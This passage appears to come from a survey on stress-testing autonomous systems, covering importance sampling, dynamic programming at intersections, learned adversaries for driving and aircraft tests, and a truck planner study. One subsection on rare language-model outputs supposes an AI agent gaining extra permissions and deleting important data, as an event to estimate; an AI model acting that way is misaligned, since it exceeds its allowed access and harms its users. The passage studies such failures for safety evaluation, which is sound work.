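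*The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) extended INDAGO to search for initial conditions that are likely to lead to failure and that differ from one another, because fifty failures are of limited use if they all have the same cause. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, this version found 5.7 new failures in parking.

Xu and colleagues measured diversity by what happened during each failure, such as the path of the parking car or the height of the humanoid's torso as it fell. They grouped similar failures into clusters and counted how many clusters each method reached, repeating this with every total from 2 to 40 clusters. DreamTest with ranking reached the most clusters for almost every total in the parking and humanoid tests. In DonkeyCar, other predictors did better when the clusters were few and broad. A method that finds more failures tends to reach more clusters,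 so the result doesn't show that DreamTest's failures are more varied than an equal number found by another method.

DreamTest did worst in DonkeyCar with a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters the best starts found so far and here began with known failures. On average, 36.8 of the 50 rollouts ended in failure, but 33.0 of those were exact repeats from the training log. The remaining 3.8 covered only about one cluster, compared with almost five under ranking. Xu and colleagues think the predictor may have been too accurate for this kind of search. It identified the dangerous region around each known failure so precisely that the search stayed there, while with less accurate predictors the search moved away and found other crashes.

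## The chance of failure from every traffic state: vehicles at an intersection

A failure predictor scores a rollout once, before it starts. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, instead calculated the probability of failure for every situation that could arise during the rollout, and used these probabilities to choose each disturbance. They wanted to find a wide range of failures, not only the most likely one.

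Their system under test was a simulated car (the "ego vehicle" in most driving papers) turning left onto a two-lane road. Cars already on that road have right of way and may go straight on or turn. The test car uses their present speeds and turn signals to work out whether it has time to cross. Every 0.18 seconds, each of the other cars can receive one of seven disturbances:

| Disturbance | Probability per step |
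|---|---|
| None | 0.976 |
| Speed up or slow down by an extra 1.5 m/s² | 0.01 each |
| Speed up or slow down by an extra 3 m/s² | 0.001 each |
| Switch the turn signal on or off | 0.001 |
| Change the driver's intention to turn | 0.001 |

Corso and colleagues had no traffic data for these probabilities, so they chose them by hand and made the larger disturbances rarer.

### Working backwards from a collision

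Let v(s) be the probability that a rollout now in state s will end in a failure, if all later disturbances follow the disturbance model. Then:

- v(s) = 1, if s is a failure;
- v(s) = 0, if the rollout has ended safely in s;
- v(s) = Σ p(x | s) · v(s′), in every other state.

The sum runs over all disturbances x, and s′ is the state that x leads to. The risk now is the average of the risks one step later, weighted by how likely each disturbance is.

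Dynamic programming solves this recursion by working backwards from the failures. The tester sets v to 1 for every collision and 0 for every other state, then repeatedly applies the recursion to all the states. After k passes, v(s) is the probability of a failure within k steps.

An invented example has four states. In "far", another car is approaching but still some way off. In "near", it is close while the test car is crossing. The other two, "collision" and "clear", end the rollout. The other driver keeps a steady speed (probability 0.80), speeds up (0.15) or speeds up hard (0.05).

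| State | Steady speed leads to | Speeding up leads to | Speeding up hard leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | clear | near | collision |
| Near | clear | collision | collision |

After one pass, v(near) = 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. The value for "far" is only 0.05, because one step is enough for a collision only if the driver speeds up hard. The second pass adds the route through "near":

v(far) = 0.80 × 0 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.08.

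A third pass changes nothing, so these are the final values.

### Choosing disturbances that lead to failure

To generate failures, the adversary picks each disturbance with probability

π(x | s) = p(x | s) · v(s′) / v(s).

This favours disturbances that are both likely in themselves and likely to lead to a failure. From "far", the adversary never chooses a steady speed. It speeds the other car up with probability 0.15 × 0.20 / 0.08 = 0.375, and speeds it up hard with probability 0.05 × 1 / 0.08 = 0.625. From "near", the two probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. Every rollout now ends in a collision:

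| Failing rollout from "far" | Probability under the disturbance model | Share of all failures | Probability under π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up hard | 0.05 | 62.5% | 0.625 |
| Speed up, then speed up | 0.0225 | 28.1% | 0.375 × 0.75 = 0.281 |
| Speed up, then speed up hard | 0.0075 | 9.4% | 0.375 × 0.25 = 0.094 |

The last two columns agree, so a tester who uses π sees each kind of failure as often as it would appear among real failures. An ideal search for the most likely failure would find only the kind in the first row, which accounts for less than two thirds of the risk.

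The columns agree because most of the v terms cancel. Take a rollout that passes through states s₁, s₂ and s₃ and ends in s₄. Its probability under π is

[p(x₁ | s₁) · v(s₂)/v(s₁)] · [p(x₂ | s₂) · v(s₃)/v(s₂)] · [p(x₃ | s₃) · v(s₄)/v(s₃)].

Both v(s₂) and v(s₃) appear once above the line and once below it, which leaves

p(x₁ | s₁) · p(x₂ | s₂) · p(x₃ | s₃) · v(s₄) / v(s₁).

If s₄ is a collision, v(s₄) is 1, so the result is the rollout's ordinary probability divided by the total probability of failure from s₁. This is the rollout's share of all failures from s₁. If the rollout ends safely, v(s₄) is 0 and π never produces it. The same cancellation works for a rollout of any length.

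Each failure also has the same importance-sampling weight, v(s₁), so the estimate of the failure rate has no variance. *Exponential convergence of adaptive importance sampling estimators for Markov chain expectations* (2018) calls a more general version of this distribution the "zero-variance measure". However, the ideal distribution depends on the average that the tester wants to estimate, as *Importance sampling of unbounded random stopping times* (2026) also points out. In practice the tester has only an approximate v and must still reweight the failures. Corso and colleagues left estimating the failure rate for future work.

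Unlike the rule for the humanoid's starting poses, this rule has no square root, because the adversary chooses every disturbance and none of them is random.

### Failures from any initial condition

The calculation of v does not depend on a particular starting state, so once the tester has v for every state, the adversary can steer towards a failure from any state where v is above zero, without a new search. With exact values, it would find a failure from every such state, whereas the general network at the pedestrian crossing found no collision from 7 of the 32 cell centres. If the exact v of a state is zero, no sequence of the modelled disturbances can cause a failure from there.

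The values also let the tester compare failures from different starts. Suppose 90% of rollouts in the example begin in "far" and 10% in "near". The overall probability of failure is 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.092, and 78% of failures begin in "far", although "near" is the more dangerous state. To sample failures from all starts as often as they really occur, the tester draws each start in proportion to its probability times v, then follows π.

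### What happens to the exponential

Corso and colleagues divided each car's position into 15 values and its speed into 15. With two lanes and a turn signal that is either on or off, one car has 15 × 15 × 2 × 2 = 900 states, and two cars together have 810,000.

Over 20 time steps, or 3.6 seconds, one other car has 7²⁰ possible disturbance sequences, about 8 × 10¹⁶. Over 40 steps it has about 6 × 10³³. The number of states is 810,000 in both cases. Simulating every disturbance once from every state takes 5.67 million simulator steps, and the tester can store the results and reuse them in every pass. Each pass is then only arithmetic, and doubling the horizon at most doubles the number of passes.

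Because v needs only one value per state, however the cars got there, the exponential growth with time disappears. The growth with the number of cars does not:

| Other cars | Disturbance sequences in 20 steps | States of the whole scene | States if each pair is separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 810,000 | 810,000 |
| 2 | 6 × 10³³ | 7 × 10⁸ | 1.6 million |
| 4 | 4 × 10⁶⁷ | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 3.2 million |

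With four other cars, a table of v at four bytes per value would take up 2.4 petabytes. There are also 7⁴ = 2,401 combinations of disturbances at each step. Simulating all of them from every state would take 45 years at a billion steps per second.

### Splitting the scene into pairs

Corso and colleagues got around this problem by calculating v separately for each pair made up of the test car and one other car, as if no one else were on the road (last column of the table). Bouton, Julian and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*, had used the same method for the opposite purpose, to help a car avoid several pedestrians. They combined the separate values by adding them or by taking the worst one, and warned that neither rule guarantees the best decision. They then trained a neural network to correct the result.

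For the intersection, Corso and colleagues combined the pairs with a learned weighted average:

ṽ(s) = w₀(s) · v_base(s) + w₁(s) · v₁ + w₂(s) · v₂ + w₃(s) · v₃ + w₄(s) · v₄.

Here v₁ to v₄ are the values for the four pairs. The base value, v_base, comes from a small neural network that takes the whole scene as input and is trained from scratch. A second network sets the five weights, which add up to 1 and change with the state. If one car is about to enter the junction while the others are far away, its pair can receive most of the weight. If none of the pairs gives a good estimate, the weight can shift to v_base.

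The design comes from *Attend, Adapt and Transfer* (Rajendran, Khapra and colleagues, 2015), where it was meant to let a learning agent draw on different earlier tasks in different situations and ignore those that would hinder it.

A weighted average can't exceed its largest input. If each of the four cars has an independent 10% chance of causing a collision, the true risk is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, but no weighting of the four pairs gives more than 10%. The base network has to supply the difference. The error may not matter much for choosing disturbances, because multiplying ṽ by the same factor in every state leaves the choice unchanged.

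### Training the weights

Corso and colleagues trained both networks on rollouts of the full five-car scene, in a loop:

1. Run rollouts in which the adversary uses the current ṽ in place of v.
2. Give each state along a rollout a target. If the rollout ended safely, the target is 0. If it failed, the target is the product of p(x | s)/π(x | s) over all the remaining steps.
3. Adjust the networks to reduce the average squared difference between ṽ and the targets.
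4. Repeat with the improved ṽ.

The product in step 2 corrects for the adversary's interference, so the targets for a state average to its true probability of failure. If ṽ were exact, every rollout from a state where failure is possible would fail, and the product would equal v(s) each time. Early in training the targets are much noisier, with many zeros and an occasional large value.

The loop learns only from states it visits. If ṽ is far too low in some dangerous state, the adversary will rarely go there, and the error may persist through many rounds of training.

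There were still 2,401 possible combinations of disturbances at each step. Corso and colleagues cut these to 28 by letting only one car act at a time. If the four drivers behaved independently with the probabilities above, two or more would act together in about 0.3% of steps, and at least once in about 6.5% of 20-step rollouts. So the restriction excludes few ordinary rollouts, but it may exclude a larger share of the failures. Two cars can still change their signals one after the other, but they can't both accelerate hard for a full second, because each extra acceleration lasts for one step.

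### Results with two and five cars

Corso and colleagues compared their method with Monte Carlo testing, uniform importance sampling and the cross-entropy method. Uniform importance sampling makes all disturbances equally likely. The cross-entropy method starts with one distribution, runs rollouts, shifts the distribution towards the disturbances that led to failures or near-failures, and repeats.

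| Method | Two cars: failure rate | Two cars: log-likelihood | Five cars: failure rate | Five cars: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0.8% | −0.31 | 0.11% | −0.44 |
| Uniform importance sampling | 5.0% | −5.29 | 3.3% | −7.37 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.9% | −0.45 | 0.27% | −0.44 |
| Dynamic programming (with learned weights for five cars) | 16.7% | −0.66 | 22.2% | −0.95 |

The log-likelihoods describe the disturbances in failing rollouts. They appear to be averages per step, since choosing evenly among the seven disturbances gives −5.27. For comparison with the two-car figures, a 16-step rollout with one mild speed-up averages −0.31, and a rollout with two mild speed-ups averages −0.60.

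Dynamic programming raised the failure rate 21-fold over Monte Carlo testing with two cars and about 200-fold with five. Corso and colleagues describe the gain over the importance sampling baselines as one to two orders of magnitude, which is right for the cross-entropy method, but the gain over uniform sampling was only 3.3-fold with two cars and 6.7-fold with five. The stronger argument against uniform sampling is that the failures it finds are extremely unlikely, because it disturbs the other car in six steps out of seven.

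The cross-entropy method probably did poorly because it used one distribution for all situations. Speeding up helps cause a collision at some moments and prevents one at others, and a single distribution can't separate the two.

In the illustrated two-car collision, the other car speeds up early on, after the test car's software has determined that there is time to cross. In the five-car example, the last car on the left switches on its turn signal but drives straight on, and the test car pulls out too soon because its software assumes the other car will turn. An engineer could change the assumptions behind both failures, which are that speeds will stay constant and that signals are truthful.

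### How accurate the probabilities were

The calculated v was a useful guide but far from exact. With exact values, every rollout from a start that can lead to a collision would have failed, but only 16.7% did. The two-car failures would also have had about the same average log-likelihood as those from Monte Carlo testing (−0.31). Their average was −0.66, or roughly two disturbances per failure where one was typical.

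The coarse grid is a likely cause. If the 15 speeds run evenly from 0 to the target speed of 29 metres per second, they are about 2 metres per second apart, while the strongest disturbance changes a car's speed by only 0.54 metres per second in one step. The effect of most disturbances therefore has to be interpolated between grid points in the table. A collision may also have been impossible from some of the starts, which would lower the failure rate even with a perfect v.

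The rate was higher with five cars than with two, although failures were naturally rarer with five. Training on full rollouts may have corrected some of the errors in the tables. But there is no result for the pairs without the learned weights, so we can't tell how much the weights contributed.

The failure rates also leave out the simulator steps needed to build the table. With two cars and 20-step rollouts, Monte Carlo testing needs about 2,500 steps per failure and dynamic programming about 120. If the table took 5.67 million steps to build, dynamic programming would use fewer steps overall only after about 2,400 failures. But building the table takes the same number of steps however rare failures are, so dynamic programming has a greater advantage when they are rare. If the car failed once in a million rollouts, Monte Carlo testing would need about 20 million steps per failure, several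 times as many as building the table.

### When the method applies

The tester must be able to read the simulator's complete state and set the simulator to any state in the table. The compiled aircraft software allowed neither, and the recurrent network used for the pedestrian crossing was designed to work without them. Corso and colleagues note in their survey that even reading the true state at every step may be difficult in a large, detailed simulator.

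The state must also contain everything that affects the future. The cars at the intersection react only to what is happening now, but the car at the pedestrian crossing smoothed its measurements over time. Its state would therefore have to include the contents of its tracker, and each extra variable with 15 values would make the table 15 times larger.

The number of possible disturbances is also a constraint, because the recursion sums over a finite list of them. Seven are easy to handle, but the crossing had six disturbance numbers per step, and with ten values for each, the sum would have a million terms for every state. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) later replaced the table with neural networks, partly for this reason.

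### Collisions that need a third car

Suppose the test car brakes for one car and another hits it from behind. Before the test car brakes, both tables give a low risk, because braking avoids a collision with the first car and the test car has nothing to brake for when paired with the second. Once it has slowed down, the second pair's value rises, because the state now includes a slow car with a fast one behind it. The adversary can then exploit the danger, but the tables don't guide it to create the danger. Only the base network could learn to do that, and such collisions would first have to occur in its training.

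Considering vehicles in pairs can also overstate a risk, because a car that would otherwise reach the junction in time to cause a collision may be stuck behind a slower one.

*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 91.5% of fatal injuries in US traffic crashes in 2018 occurred in crashes involving one or two vehicles. This suggests that most serious crashes can be modelled by considering vehicles in pairs. But the count might leave out a driver who forces someone else to swerve and then drives on without being hit.

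Feng and colleagues used nearly the same product to test cars on a simulated motorway. They multiplied the probability of each manoeuvre by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash with the test car. At each step they altered the behaviour of at most one vehicle, the one with the highest total, and let the others drive normally. This changed fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the test car. They measured crash rates to the same precision with about 500 times fewer tests for one driving model and 6,000 times fewer for another.

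They also estimated the chance of a crash without examining the test car's software, by replacing the car with standard models of human driving. They ran the real software only in the final tests. For one car following another, the state consisted of only a speed, the gap and the difference in speed, and learning the crash probabilities took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. They mixed in some ordinary behaviour to limit the effect of errors, because the models might behave differently from the real car. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a driving test that uses this kind of simulated traffic and that an independent body could run without access to the manufacturer's software.

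Crashes involving several vehicles still occurred, though the simulation altered only one vehicle at a time. In one example from Feng and colleagues, the test car changes lanes to avoid a vehicle cutting in and collides with a second vehicle that is also cutting in. The simulation chooses again at every step which vehicle to alter, so it can alter the second one as soon as the test car starts to change lanes.

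## Estimating how often failures occur in long rollouts

Importance sampling can turn the results of a failure search into a failure rate, but it becomes less reliable as rollouts get longer. The weights can vary so much that a handful of rollouts determine the estimate.

### How the weights grow

Each step contributes its own ratio, so the weight of a rollout with T steps is a product:

w = [p(x₁ | s₁) / q(x₁ | s₁)] · [p(x₂ | s₂) / q(x₂ | s₂)] · … · [p(x_T | s_T) / q(x_T | s_T)].

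Small differences between the proposal and the disturbance model multiply quickly. If the proposal makes each of 300 disturbance numbers just 2% more likely than the disturbance model does, the weight is about 1/380, and if it makes each 2% less likely, the weight is about 430.

Suppose the 300 numbers of the crosswalk test are independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proposal shifts every mean to μ. The ratio for one number x is exp(−μx + μ²/2), and its average square under the proposal is exp(μ²). For 300 numbers, the average squared weight (the second moment) is therefore

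exp(300 · μ²).

With a shift of 0.2, this is exp(12), or about 160,000. With a shift of 0.3, it is exp(27), or about 5 × 10¹¹. The average weight is 1 in both cases, so most weights must be tiny and a few enormous. With the smaller shift, half of all weights are below 0.0025, and about one rollout in 3,800 supplies half of the total, compared with about one in 10 million with the larger shift. A tester who runs 1,000 rollouts will probably see none of these, and can't easily tell from the sampled weights that they are missing.

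### When the proposal matches the failures

The tester only needs the weights of rollouts that fail, and these can be small even when other weights are enormous. Suppose the system fails when the 300 numbers add up to more than 60, for instance because many small sensor errors are in the same direction. The probability of this is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. Shifting each number by 0.2 raises the average sum to 60, so half of the rollouts fail. The enormous weights belong to rollouts with small sums, which don't fail, and every failing rollout has a weight below 0.0025.

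Now suppose the system fails when a single number, at one critical step, exceeds 3.46. The probability is the same, but shifting all 300 numbers by 0.2 hardly makes this failure more common, and the weight still includes the ratios for the other 299 numbers. The last column below gives the number of rollouts needed for a standard error of 10%.

| Failure depends on | Proposal | Rollouts that fail | Rollouts needed |
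|---|---|---|---|
| Either | None (Monte Carlo) | 0.027% | 380,000 |
| Sum of all 300 numbers | Shift all 300 by 0.2 | 50% | 390 |
| One number | Shift all 300 by 0.2 | 0.055% | 29 billion |
| One number | Shift that number by 3.46 | 50% | 390 |

A good proposal changes the disturbances that cause the failure and leaves the others unchanged. This is harder when a system can fail in several ways. In *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling*, Zhao and Chen (2025) studied two queues in series, where the rare event is the total number of waiting jobs reaching a limit. A standard method simulates a busier version of the network and reweights the results. However, the total can reach the limit by different paths, and a busier network that keeps the weights stable on one path can make their variance extremely large on another.

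Zhao and Chen replaced the product with a single ratio, which compares how often the two networks visit a given state in the long run. A neural network learns this ratio from simulation data. Their estimates had lower mean squared errors than the standard method's. The method doesn't directly apply to the crosswalk, because those rollouts begin at a chosen start and stop at a collision, so they have no long-run frequencies to compare.

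### Choosing each disturbance from the current state

A fixed shift can't match failures that depend on timing. A state-dependent proposal, q(x | s), gives a distribution for the next disturbance based on the current state. At the crosswalk, it could leave the sensor readings unchanged while the car is far away and alter them in the last second when braking would still help. The ideal version needs the exact failure probability v(s) for every state, so in larger problems a neural network has to approximate it.

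One such proposal can work for many initial conditions, because each initial condition is just another state. If the tester draws initial conditions from their real distribution, their probability appears in both p and q and cancels, so the weight depends only on the disturbances.

Drawing starts this way can still waste most of the rollouts. Suppose one start in 1,000 leads to failure with probability 0.1 and the others never do, so the overall failure probability is 10⁻⁴. Monte Carlo testing needs about a million rollouts for a relative standard error of 10%. Even with a perfect rule for choosing the disturbances, the tester still needs about 100,000, because so few rollouts begin at a dangerous start. The tester could avoid most of these by also sampling dangerous starts more often, as in the humanoid test.

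### Learned proposals in 2022 and 2024

In 2022, Corso and colleagues trained state-dependent proposals on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller tries to keep upright while random torques push it. With continuously varying torques, the rod fell about twice in 100,000 rollouts of 20 steps.

The more successful algorithm runs a batch of rollouts with the current proposal, ranks them by how close they came to failure and treats the closest few as failures. It then adjusts the network to make those rollouts more likely, counting each in proportion to its weight. As the proposal improves, rollouts must come closer to failure to be counted, until only real failures are. A second algorithm learns the chance of failure after each possible disturbance and builds the proposal from that.

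Each method had 50,000 rollouts per trial, in which Monte Carlo testing produces one fall on average. Over ten trials, the Monte Carlo estimates were off by about 100% on average. The first algorithm was off by 51% when it used one network, with estimates about half the true value. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, and the network had learned to cause falls on only one side. The estimates from the ten trials were close to one another, so repeating the test would not have revealed the mistake. The estimator is unbiased in theory, because a Gaussian proposal gives some probability to every torque, but the rare rollouts with huge weights that would have corrected the estimate hardly ever occur in 50,000 attempts.

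Using two networks solved the problem. The algorithm assigned each rollout to the network more likely to produce it, so each network specialised in one side, and the average error fell to 10%. Corso and colleagues also report that both algorithms failed in early experiments when the disturbance at each step consisted of many numbers.

Delecki and colleagues overcame this limit in 2024 with SPAIS, an algorithm that changes how the proposal learns. SPAIS keeps a set of rollouts and repeatedly draws a possible replacement for each one from the current proposal. It always accepts the replacement if its weight is higher than the existing rollout's, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new weight to the old. Over many rounds, this shifts the set towards failures in roughly their true proportions, and the network trains on the set. Because the set may contain no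 failures early on, the weights used in this step also count near misses, but for less than failures.

The table shows the average error over ten trials of 50,000 rollouts each. The cross-entropy method here uses one distribution at every step, whatever the state.

| System | Disturbance numbers per rollout | Failure probability | Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | 2022 algorithm | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
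| Pendulum | 20 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Crosswalk | 500 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 1,200 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

Delecki and colleagues estimated the true probabilities from 10 million Monte Carlo rollouts. For the pendulum, these contained about 200 failures, giving a standard error of about 7%, so the test couldn't have detected an error much smaller than 6%. The reported errors also come from only ten trials. Monte Carlo testing should produce about three failures per trial in both the crosswalk and F-16 tests, so its errors should be similar, but they were 28% and 74%.

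The F-16 result is still convincing because the difference is large and the rollouts are long. The aircraft starts in a dive with its wings tilted, and the controller levels the wings before pulling up. SPAIS increased the error in the measured tilt just before the controller would have pulled up, which delayed the pull-up.

That aircraft always started from the same altitude and attitude. In the collision avoidance test, the other aircraft's starting state varied at random, and SPAIS had its largest error there. Varying the start may have made the problem harder, but the systems differ in too many other ways to tell.

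### Altering traffic only at critical moments

Most of a drive has no bearing on any crash. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) describes a test that draws only the critical actions of other drivers from an altered distribution, and draws the rest from their natural one. An action drawn from its natural distribution has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the weight. In the Gaussian example, shifting five numbers by one standard deviation each gives the weight a second moment of exp(5), or about 150, while shifting all 300 gives exp(300).

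The tester then needs to know which moments are critical and what the other drivers should do in them. Henry Liu, Shuo Feng and others used a method called dense reinforcement learning to train neural networks to make these decisions, and published the results in *Nature* in 2023. According to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the method removes the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and keeps the dangerous moments, such as a driver running a red light.

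*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) gives the steps for a later version. It calls a state critical if the estimated chance of a crash from there, averaged over several estimates, is above zero. Training starts from critical states, deletes the uncritical ones and links each critical state to the next. Suppose a recorded drive of 1,000 steps, five of them critical, ends in a crash. An algorithm that passes information about the crash back one step per update needs about 1,000 updates to reach the start of the drive, but only about five after the deletions.

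If the estimates miss a dangerous moment, the other drivers behave naturally in it, so the estimated failure rate remains unbiased, but it may be very noisy. Suppose a crash of this kind happens once in a million rollouts and the tester runs 10,000. The crash probably won't occur, and the estimated rate will leave it out. If it does occur and the rollout contains no altered actions, its weight is 1, and it adds 10⁻⁴ to the estimated rate, which is 100 times the crash's true rate.

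The researchers drove real cars among virtual vehicles on an urban test track in Ann Arbor and a highway track in Ypsilanti. Michigan Engineering reports that the trained virtual vehicles made testing thousands of times faster and could cut the miles required by 99.99%, a factor of 10,000. The headline of its article gives a factor of 1,000 for time and cost.

### A crash rate for Autoware

In 2026, Liu and colleagues used this kind of traffic to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The car drove laps of a simulation of the Ann Arbor track, which has intersections, roundabouts and a main road. The simulator placed the other vehicles at random for each lap. As in the methods above, the probability of the starting traffic cancels out of the weight.

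Simulated drivers based on normal traffic data may not crash as often as real ones, so Liu and colleagues added human error. At every step, each vehicle has a small chance of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. They tuned these chances to match the mix of crash types in real statistics. The simulated drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This close match doesn't establish that the drivers behave realistically around a self-driving car in the seconds before a crash. The weights can't correct for any unrealistic behaviour, because they only convert results from the altered traffic back to the simulated natural traffic.

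As in the earlier motorway tests, the proposal keeps some natural behaviour at critical moments, which limits the weights. If the natural share is 10%, the ratio at that step can't exceed 10. Liu and colleagues set the mixing parameter to 3,000, which can't be a share, so it is unclear how much natural behaviour they kept.

After about 3,500 laps, the team estimated that Autoware crashes 3.01 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. This rate excludes errors in perception, because the simulator gave the software the true positions of other vehicles. The team also found a fault, since fixed by the developers, that made the car get stuck in a small roundabout only when another vehicle was in a particular position relative to the car. They saw a variety of crashes when they drove laps on the real track with virtual traffic, but they intended these laps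 as a demonstration.

At one crash every 330 miles, Monte Carlo testing can check the estimate, since 33,000 simulated miles would contain about 100 crashes. For a car as safe as an average human driver, the same check would take 33 million miles. The method is most useful for cars that safe, but a test on Autoware can't show how accurate it would be for them.

### Rare outputs of language models

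A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It usually draws each token at random from a distribution that depends on the text so far, so the same prompt can produce many different outputs. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often the output for a fixed prompt has some rare property, such as a harmful action by an AI agent. They point out that with a billion users, even a one-in-a-billion failure could occur many times.

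The number of possible outputs from a language model grows exponentially with length, as it does for rollouts. GPT-2 Small, an early model, has 50,257 possible tokens at each step, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens. The weight of an output is also a product of ratios, one for each token.

Their proposal is a copy of the model with altered internal parameters. It depends on the state without further design, because a language model already bases each token on everything before it. Training uses a score that rises as the event becomes more likely, even if no sample contains the event yet. It also penalises the copy for moving too far from the original, and adjusts this penalty according to how uneven the weights are.

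They split the variance of the estimate into two parts. Let μ be the true probability, N the number of samples and r the share of samples that contain the event. Then

variance = (μ² / N) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where D measures how unevenly the proposal has amplified the different ways in which the event can happen. In the Gaussian example with a matched proposal, r is 0.5, the first term is 1 and the second is about 2.9. A proposal that produces one version of the event over and over can have a high r and still give a poor estimate, because D is large. The one-sided pendulum network had this problem.

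Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). They had separate estimates of all the probabilities to compare against. In one family of events, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as Monte Carlo testing, even with training included.

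The individual estimates are rough. For GPT-2 events rarer than 10⁻⁷, with 128 samples per estimate after training, 95% of repeated estimates fell within about 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of 16) of the true value, on average across events. The estimate for an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸ might therefore be anywhere from 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. That range still distinguishes it from an event with a probability of 10⁻⁵, whereas 128 Monte Carlo samples would almost certainly contain neither event.

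The method also depends on the training score. Suppose the event is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. A score that rewards any delete command wastes some samples on harmless attempts but covers the whole event. If the score omits one way of deleting data, the proposal may sample it too rarely, and the estimate will then usually be too low.

The prompt corresponds to the initial condition, and Yang and colleagues keep it fixed while they train a proposal for one event. A developer who wanted the failure rate across many prompts would have to train a proposal for each, or test whether one proposal works for several.

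## A commercial truck planner tested in 2026

In July 2026, Warner and colleagues published a study of a self-driving truck in which they tried one trained adversary in several starting situations. They don't name the maker of the planner, the software that chooses the truck's path, but three of the nine authors work for Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary that helped pay for the work. Torc wants to bring driverless long-haul trucks to market in the US in 2027, according to its *The collaboration aims to advance autonomous trucking safety through cutting-edge AI research* (2025).

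Most earlier studies of this kind tested simple academic driver models. An exception was *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues at Waymo, 2024), which used real-world data from autonomous vehicles and found ten times as many issues as Monte Carlo testing did. The truck study was the first to run adaptive stress testing (AST) on a commercial planner.

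### The cut-in

The truck drives along a highway and another vehicle moves into its lane just ahead. At each time step, the adversary adds an error to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position, both along the road and across it. The adversary doesn't control the other vehicle, so every collision comes from these errors in the truck's perception.

Jerry Lopez of Torc, a co-author, explained this design in FleetOwner's *Torc joins Stanford to make autonomous trucks safer* (2025). He said that fog, dust, rain and blocked cameras make perception noisy, and that a planner with noisy information is prone to mistakes.

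The disturbance model is a Gaussian centred on zero, with standard deviations of

- 0.02x + 1 along the road,
- 0.00625y + 0.2 across it,

where x and y are the distances to the other vehicle in each direction, presumably in metres. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, typical errors are about 2 metres along the road and 22 centimetres across it.

Warner and colleagues treat this as an upper bound on the noise of any acceptable sensor. But a Gaussian assigns some probability to errors of any size, so an adversary can still cause collisions with errors that a sensor meeting the requirement would almost never make.

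The planner ran unmodified in Object Sim, a commercial simulator from Applied Intuition. The search algorithm exchanged data with the simulation through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, so it could treat the planner as a black box.

In 2,000 Monte Carlo rollouts with this noise, the commercial planner had no collisions. By the 3/p rule, the tester can be 95% confident that its collision rate in this cut-in is below 0.15%, or about one in 670. This assurance is modest, because a planner that crashed in one of every 1,000 cut-ins on average would still have a 14% chance of completing all 2,000 rollouts without a collision. But the noise was severe enough to make the Intelligent Driver Model, the basis of the crosswalk car, collide in 40% of rollouts.

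### Adaptive stress testing with soft actor-critic

Warner and colleagues trained the AST adversary with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The actor is the policy, which here chooses the sensor errors, and the critic is a network that estimates how much reward will follow. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes the actor as trying to earn a high reward while acting as randomly as possible. The randomness keeps it from settling on the first method that works.

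The algorithm also stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly, which *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) lists as one of the algorithm's main components. Reusing experience matters for the truck because each rollout took between half a minute and just over a minute.

The results depended heavily on the training settings. Before the main runs, Warner and colleagues tried 15 combinations of settings with 300 rollouts each. They don't say which planner they used, so these trials may have used a simpler driver model. With a learning rate of 0.0003, 96% of rollouts ended in a collision, compared with only 3% at 0.001. Lowering α, the penalty for a rollout without a collision, from 10,000 to 1,000 reduced the collision rate from 96% to 72% but made the rollouts more plausible, raising their average log-probability from −5,360 to −2,124.

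### Diffusion-based failure sampling

The other search was DiFS, from *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024). It aims to sample all kinds of failure in proportion to how likely they are, instead of finding the single most likely one.

DiFS uses a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. During training, each example is mixed with random numbers in many small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and the network learns to reverse the steps. It can then turn fresh random numbers into a new example. In DiFS, an example is the complete sequence of sensor errors for one rollout.

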